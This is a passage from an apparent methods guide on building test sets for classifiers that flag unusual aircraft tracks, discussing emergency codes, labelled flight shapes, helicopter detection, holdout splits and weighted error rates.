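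Searching by code also leaves out some of the most relevant flights. Flightradar24 points out that a crew already talking to air traffic control may see no need to send 7700. The crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 didn't send it after a door plug blew out of the cabin. An aircraft whose transponder has lost power can't send a code.

For a realistic test, the team should hide the emergency code from the classifier and start each track near the start of the emergency. The collection records the code with each position, so a program can find when the crew set it. Since a crew may begin the descent before changing the code, the track should start a few minutes before the change.

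### Loops, figure eights and zigzags

Gingrass gives the most detailed count of unusual shapes. The thesis abstract reports 11,303 tracks, but the body reports 10,920, which matches the sum of the counts for the nine shapes.

| Shape | Tracks in the full set | Tracks in the test | Recognized in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,477 | 1,495 | 95% |
| Straight with slight deviations | 1,351 | 266 | 32% |
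| Sinusoidal or zigzag | 909 | 176 | 14% |
| Parabola | 610 | 134 | 0% |
| Switchback | 240 | 46 | 17% |
| Single loop | 141 | 31 | 48% |
| Out and back | 93 | 17 | 47% |
| Figure eight | 55 | 11 | 9% |
| Multiple loops | 44 | 8 | 25% |

The labels describe only the shape of a flight on a map, and nobody recorded what each aircraft was doing. The 909 zigzags seem likely to include survey flights, and the loops may include police aircraft and pilots in training. A tester would have to look up the aircraft to find out whether a zigzag was a survey, a detour around storms or a military patrol.

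The set also leaves out altitude. The network received only changes of direction and the tightness of turns, computed from 20 points per track. The two people who labeled the tracks looked at two-dimensional plots. An airliner that dives to 10,000 feet while keeping its heading would count as straight.

More than 7,000 of the roughly 18,000 tracks that the two people examined fitted none of the nine shapes, and the thesis excluded them. Some were presumably faulty recordings, but the strangest flights were probably among them too. A tester might learn more from these excluded tracks than from the 7,477 straight-line tracks.

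The remaining labels are also uncertain, as the two labellers disagreed on about 21.5 per cent of the tracks they both labelled. With labels this noisy, a test can't establish an error rate of 1 per cent, however many flights it includes, unless someone checks the disputed labels.

A test with few tracks of a rare shape, such as out-and-back, gives only a rough estimate of how often a classifier recognizes that shape. In the test, the network recognized 8 of 17 out-and-back tracks, or 47 per cent. In a second experiment, which used every track for testing in turn, it recognized 14 of 93, or 15 per cent. The first result is compatible with a true rate from about 23 to 72 per cent. The second falls below that range, so chance doesn't fully explain the drop. Gingrass suggests that the second experiment left the network with too few training examples of the rare shapes. Overall accuracy fell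 only from 71 to 70 per cent.

### Helicopters and other special flights

Some unusual flights are already in the logs but unlabelled. *Helicopter Track Identification with Autoencoder* (Wang, Lucic and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find helicopters at airports where many tracks have no aircraft type.

An autoencoder network compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The team trained one on the last 100 points of known helicopter arrivals, so it rebuilds similar arrivals well and other tracks badly. A track is classified as a helicopter if the rebuilding error is below a threshold and the track doesn't look like a runway landing. The second condition removes light aeroplanes, which were hard to distinguish from helicopters by rebuilding error alone.

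At Grand Canyon West Airport in June 2019, the method found 959 helicopter tracks, while a search by aircraft type and call sign found 70. At Phoenix Deer Valley in October 2019, where about 70 per cent of tracks had no aircraft type, the method found 392 and the search found 17. Wang and colleagues checked results against the US aircraft registry and report that it confirmed all 392.

This is an easy way to enlarge a test set, but it favours helicopters that fly like other helicopters. The team suggests setting the threshold at, for example, the 80th percentile of the errors on the training tracks, which would treat a fifth of the known helicopters as outliers, and the runway condition removes more. The method also worked less well at the other five airports. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the helicopters' very diverse behaviour at two of them, Dallas Love Field and Washington National.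 The 959 tracks are therefore mostly typical arrivals at one airport, many of them perhaps by the same few aircraft. They include no departures, hovering or searches because the team used only arrivals.

The Classi-Fly dataset has about ten times as many police and other surveillance aircraft as the set of 41, though it too may lack the least typical ones.

traffic also has examples of rarer flights, including zero-gravity flights, calibration flights and aircraft at the 2020 Tour de France. Zero-gravity flights are particularly useful because a large civil jet repeatedly climbs and dives far more steeply than an airliner. They are too few to support an error rate, but a single failure on one would be worth investigating.

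Data sets built for anomaly detection can cover a narrower range of flights than readers might expect from their names. Fried (2020), in *ADS-B Air Traffic for Anomalous Trajectory Detection*, collected data on flights cruising off the west coasts of Ireland and Portugal, and the Portuguese part covers four hours of one day. Such flights include few of the low, slow or turning aircraft that a classifier might mistake for drones.

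A team also has to define "unusual" before counting. Tanner and Strohmeier, in *Anomalies in air traffic data*, stress that the method depends on the question. They describe collective anomalies, in which each data point is normal but the combination isn't. A survey pattern fits this description, because every leg is ordinary level flight and only the series of reversals is odd. A classifier that looks at 20 seconds of track may therefore treat most of a survey flight as normal and react only to the turns. The team should count the whole survey as one flight, and as one error if any part of it receives a threat label.

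### What to hold out

The same flights can answer different questions depending on how a team divides them between training and testing.

| Held out for the test | What the score measures | Main weakness for unusual flights |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of flights | Performance on more of the same traffic | The same aircraft and operators appear on both sides |
| Whole aircraft | Performance on new airframes | Few unusual flights, of kinds already in training |
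| Whole regions | Performance with new routes and local customs | The number and kinds of unusual flights are left to chance |
| Whole behaviours | Performance on a kind of flight absent from training | Someone has to label the behaviours |
| A separate set of unusual flights | The error rate for each kind in the set | The set doesn't represent normal traffic |

A random split is the easiest to make and usually gives the highest score. Holding out whole aircraft, as Classi-Fly did, stops a classifier from scoring well by recognizing how a particular aircraft usually flies. Holding out a region is stricter, because a model trained on European airline routes might be tested on crop-spraying flights in the American Midwest, with no such flights in its training data. But if accuracy falls, the team won't know whether the crop-sprayers, different receivers or a different mix of airliners caused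 the drop until it scores the groups separately.

Holding out a behaviour comes closest to the situation a defender should worry about. The team removes every survey flight from the training data, trains the classifier and tests it on the survey flights. It can then repeat this with emergency descents, aerobatics and so on. Because the final classifier should train on all these behaviours, the results estimate, from a handful of cases, how it will treat the next kind of civil flight that nobody thought of, rather than how it will treat survey flights. If the classifier labels four out of six held-out behaviours as threats, more examples of those six will give little assurance about a seventh.

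Artificial anomalies can add variety. *DAE* (2021), which presents an anomaly detector for air traffic, exports OpenSky flights to a platform that creates anomalies in them. A tester could likewise insert a rapid descent into an ordinary airline flight and control its height, timing and steepness. However, a hundred versions of one inserted descent don't count as independent flights, and the editing may leave traces that a real descent doesn't have. Testers should therefore score real and altered flights separately.

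The team can add a separate set of real unusual flights without changing the main test. It can collect as many as it can find, however rare they are, and still use the weighted average to calculate the overall error rate. Suppose it tests 2,000 ordinary flights with ten errors and 300 unusual ones with 120 errors. The pooled error rate is 5.7 per cent, which does not apply to real traffic. Weighting the two groups by 0.999 and 0.001 gives 0.54 per cent, as before, but the team now also has a reliable error rate for unusual flights, 40 per cent.

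For each kind of flight, the team should publish the number of flights and aircraft, the number of errors and the upper limit on the error rate. "Two errors in 31 emergency descents, upper limit 19 per cent" looks much worse than 99.46 per cent, but it is far more useful to someone deciding how much to trust an alarm about a descending airliner.

If engineers study the two errors, change the classifier and test it again on the same 31 flights, a perfect score may only show that they fixed those two cases. They need new flights for a fair second test. A team with few unusual flights should therefore keep some of them from the engineers until the design is final, even though the classifier would probably benefit from training on them.
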